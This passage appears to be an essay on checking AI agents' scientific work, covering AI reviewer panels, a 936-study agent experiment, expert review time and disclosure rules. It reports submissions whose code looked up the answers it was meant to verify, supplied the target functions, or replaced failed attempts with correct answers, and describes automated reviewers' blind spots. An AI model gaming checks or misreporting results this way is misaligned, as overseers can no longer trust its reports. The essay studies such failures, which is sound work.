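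A second agent, the critical reviewer, does receive the instructions and checks the work against them line by line. It also compares the analysis with published ones and the agents' earlier documents. A third agent suggests improvements, and others check the references and typesetting.

The panel also includes a plot validator, which runs programmed checks on the numbers behind the figures. It raises an alarm if a count of events is negative, an efficiency is above 100%, a fit has not converged or a systematic uncertainty is larger than the quantity itself. An agent called the arbiter reads all the reviews and decides whether the work passes, needs revision or should go to a human. It can overrule the other reviewers but is not allowed to downgrade these alarms. Language models can explain away impossible results, as one did with the deep-sea fish in an inland garden.

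The alarms catch only gross errors. One goes off if a fit is very poor (chi-squared per degree of freedom above 5), but none detects fits that look too good. They would therefore have missed the faulty test in the Higgs analysis that gave a *p*-value of about 0.99 for every fit. They would also miss a Z width that is 1.8% too low.

In its best-documented success, the panel made the agents withdraw an overstated claim about the Lund plane, which came from handling correlated uncertainties too simply. Suppose, for illustration, that ten measurements are each 1.5 uncertainties above the prediction. If their errors are independent, the average is 1.5 × √10 = 4.7 of its own uncertainties too high, which most physicists would take very seriously. If one shared error moves all ten together, the average is only 1.5 uncertainties too high, which is unremarkable. Counting five agreeing runs as five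 independent pieces of evidence ignores shared errors in the same way.

These reviewers and the agents that wrote the analyses all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each reviewer started with an empty memory, so it couldn't copy the previous agent's reasoning, but a misconception Claude had learned in training could affect both the analysis and the review. The reviewers also let through some figures that Moreno and colleagues call "fully nonsensical". Particle physics collaborations keep their internal reviews private, so the model had probably seen few examples of how experienced reviewers find mistakes.

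### The 936-study experiment

A much larger experiment tested how well AI reviewers work and how much running the code helps. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, in which agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. Most of the studies were experiments on fairly small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, less than four cents each.

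The journal's referees read only the text of each paper. An editor also had 276 of their criticisms turned into scripts and run on the data to check whether the criticised paper's main conclusion still held.

| Test | Result |
|---|---:|
| Flawed drafts in which referees caught the flaw | 11 of 16 |
| Corrected drafts that drew the same objection | 10 of 16 |
| Major criticisms that overturned the main conclusion | 77 of 156 |
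| Minor criticisms that overturned the main conclusion | 24 of 120 |

The referees caught 11 of 16 flaws but objected to the corrected drafts almost as often. If half of all drafts were flawed, an objection would be right 52% of the time, little better than chance. The corrected drafts described the limitation, and the referees apparently reacted to the description. The journal's editor, itself an agent, said that text-only referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

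Running the criticisms as code showed which ones were important. About half of the major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion, so an author who accepted all of them without testing would often have withdrawn a sound result. The minor criticisms were also worth running, because they accounted for 24 of the 101 overturned conclusions. But the scripts may contain mistakes, so someone should check a script before abandoning a finding because of it.

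When the referees were unavailable, the editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Removing the leak reduced its accuracy from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

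Agents were also good at comparing reported numbers with the saved output files. Their audits reproduced every main finding they tested. Agents were much worse at interpreting the numbers. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as evidence that a model's ability to improve itself had collapsed.

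About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. In separate trials, agents with access to one another's scores converged on an early high-scoring idea instead of exploring others. Repeated runs should therefore not have access to each other's answers until all have finished.

These results probably carry over only partly to legacy data. Running an agent's code on an old file can expose a leaked answer or a conclusion that depends on one outlier. But if a laboratory changed its units in 1983 and nobody recorded the change, both the agent's code and the reviewer's script would use the wrong values.

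### How long an expert needs

A human expert may know about the change of units but has limited time. Mitchener and colleagues report that an average Kosmos run produces three or four discovery narratives, each with 25 claims based on eight or nine agent tasks, for a total of 75 to 100 claims and 24 to 36 tasks. They estimate that an expert needs two hours for a data analysis and 15 minutes to read a paper.

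The table uses these figures to estimate how long a check would take. It assumes that claims divide among data analysis, literature and interpretation in the same proportions as the 102 statements that experts graded, that checking a literature claim means reading one paper, and that judging an interpretation takes 15 minutes. The second row counts every task as a data analysis. The 20 minutes per task in the last row is a guess.

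| Method | Three narratives | Four narratives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Check every claim from scratch | 90 hours | 119 hours |
| Redo each underlying task once | 48 hours | 72 hours |
| Read the agent's existing work, 20 minutes per task | 8 hours | 12 hours |

Checking every claim in a Kosmos report from scratch would take one person two to three working weeks, while Kosmos takes at most 12 hours to produce the report. A laboratory that ran Kosmos every week would soon have a backlog of unchecked reports. The check would still take only about 13–17% of the time that Mitchener and colleagues estimate a human would need for the whole project (4.1 months at 174 hours a month).

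Reading the agent's existing notebooks is much faster than redoing the analysis, but it is a weaker check because the expert follows the agent's reasoning and may accept the same mistake. Redoing the eight or nine tasks behind one discovery would take 16 to 18 hours. If only that discovery matters to the laboratory, this is probably a better use of an expert's time than skimming the whole report. Checking a random sample of claims helps estimate the error rate but leaves most of the errors in the report.

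Estimates of the time AI saves often omit the time spent checking its work. Clinical Laboratory International reports the Robin team's claim that the system reduces the thinking work in one round of discovery from about 900 human hours to less than two. The lower figure presumably doesn't include the hours human analysts spent confirming Finch's conclusions.

The review backlog can grow even faster in theoretical work. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) report in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that within weeks, agents produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. They estimate that fully reviewing this output would take them months.

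Experts also miss things, as when the physicists who directed the thrust measurement overlooked contradictions in the agents' note. They can also be inconsistent. When Ghareeb and colleagues showed experts the same pair of proposed treatments twice, the experts chose the same one 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Their AI judge did so 88% of the time, but it could be consistently wrong. Experts may well do better at finding a faulty line of code, because that is easier to do consistently than choosing between treatments.

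A laboratory can estimate how many errors its experts miss by planting known errors in an analysis before they review it. Suppose it adds 10 errors to an agent's analysis, and an expert finds 7 of them along with 14 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the 14 are about 70% of the total, so there were about 20 real errors and about 6 remain. The number remaining is probably higher, because people tend to plant errors that they know how to look for.

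### One approval point or several

The two groups that re-analysed ALEPH data disagree about when humans should check the work. Badea and colleagues required a physicist to approve every important step, including event selection, detector correction, the combination of uncertainties, the figures and the interpretation, and treated each step's output as provisional until then. Moreno and colleagues let their agents work without human help until a single approval point, just before the analysis of the full data.

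The main argument for frequent approval is that a physicist can examine one small piece of work before anything else depends on it. If Badea and colleagues had not found the excess at one angle around the beam until the end, they would have had to redo the detector correction and recalculate the uncertainties. Someone reading only the final thrust distribution might have missed it.

The argument for a single approval point is that expert attention is scarcer than computing time. AI reviewers can remove the mechanical errors first, so the physicist can concentrate on the physics. A single approval point also reduces waiting, since five approvals that each take a day would add five days to a ten-hour analysis. If the physicist finds a mistake, the agents can redo the work overnight. Moreno and colleagues also placed this point before the full result is visible, as physicists do in blinded analyses,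 so that the answer can't influence the physicist's objections.

This works only if the physicist finds the mistake. Agents prepare the summary, draft report and checklist that the physicist receives. The code and other files are available, but a busy physicist may not open them. If the agents misunderstood something at the start and their reviewers did too, the summary will probably look fine.

Moreno and colleagues also want experts to validate the final result before anyone treats it as science, though they admit that they have not vetted all their own analyses to that standard. The two groups differ mainly on how much a human should see along the way. Nature Asia reported that the teams behind Robin and Google's Co-Scientist promised a scientist would always be "in the loop", and both arrangements would fit that promise.

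Neither group ran the same analysis both ways, so it isn't clear which arrangement catches more errors. The frequent approvals didn't remove the contradictions from the thrust note, and the single approval didn't prevent the wrong Z width, although the agents reported its likely cause. Both groups also used well-studied data. The case for an early human check is much stronger in an archive of private notebooks, where neither the agents nor their AI reviewers can look up what a code means.

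### Disclosure and responsibility

Readers need to know which parts of a study AI produced and who checked them. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has said since 2023 that AI tools should not be listed as authors, because they can't be responsible for the work. It asks authors to disclose their use of AI and to describe it in the methods section if AI analysed the data.

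In June 2026, Moreno and colleagues wrote that particle physics collaborations would need to update their rules on authorship and internal review for AI-assisted work, with clear standards for disclosure and responsibility. They also suggested extra checks for such work, including having someone independently rewrite the code for the most important results. Both ALEPH groups hold that humans remain responsible for what they publish, even if agents wrote all the code.

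Moreno and colleagues name the models, reproduce their prompts in full, publish the code and identify the two analyses they examined most closely, so a reader can give those two results more weight than the other four. A sentence saying that "AI assisted with the analysis" meets a basic disclosure rule but gives the reader much less information.

Disclosure should also cover what people did to the agents' output. For the Alzheimer's study, Mitchener and colleagues explain that they ran Kosmos for 35 cycles but preferred the more coherent discoveries from cycle 8. They wrote new titles and summaries for these discoveries, and Kosmos used them to produce the final report. Their changes may well have improved the report, but a reader who didn't know about them would overestimate what Kosmos had done alone.

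Fa and Culjak want journals to go further and require a package of data and code that reviewers can run, using an agent to try to refute the paper's main claim. The 936-study experiment supports this, since its text-only reviews were nearly useless until someone ran them as code. But the package would also need the original files and notes on how to interpret them, because an agent given only a cleaned table couldn't find a mistake made during the cleaning.

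Naming a person responsible for the work doesn't give them time to check it. Gusev and Bernal Neira released their agents' unedited output with a warning that they hadn't been able to review it all, so readers at least know they can't rely on it yet. If researchers submitted similar work to a journal under their own names without that warning, readers would reasonably assume somebody had checked it.
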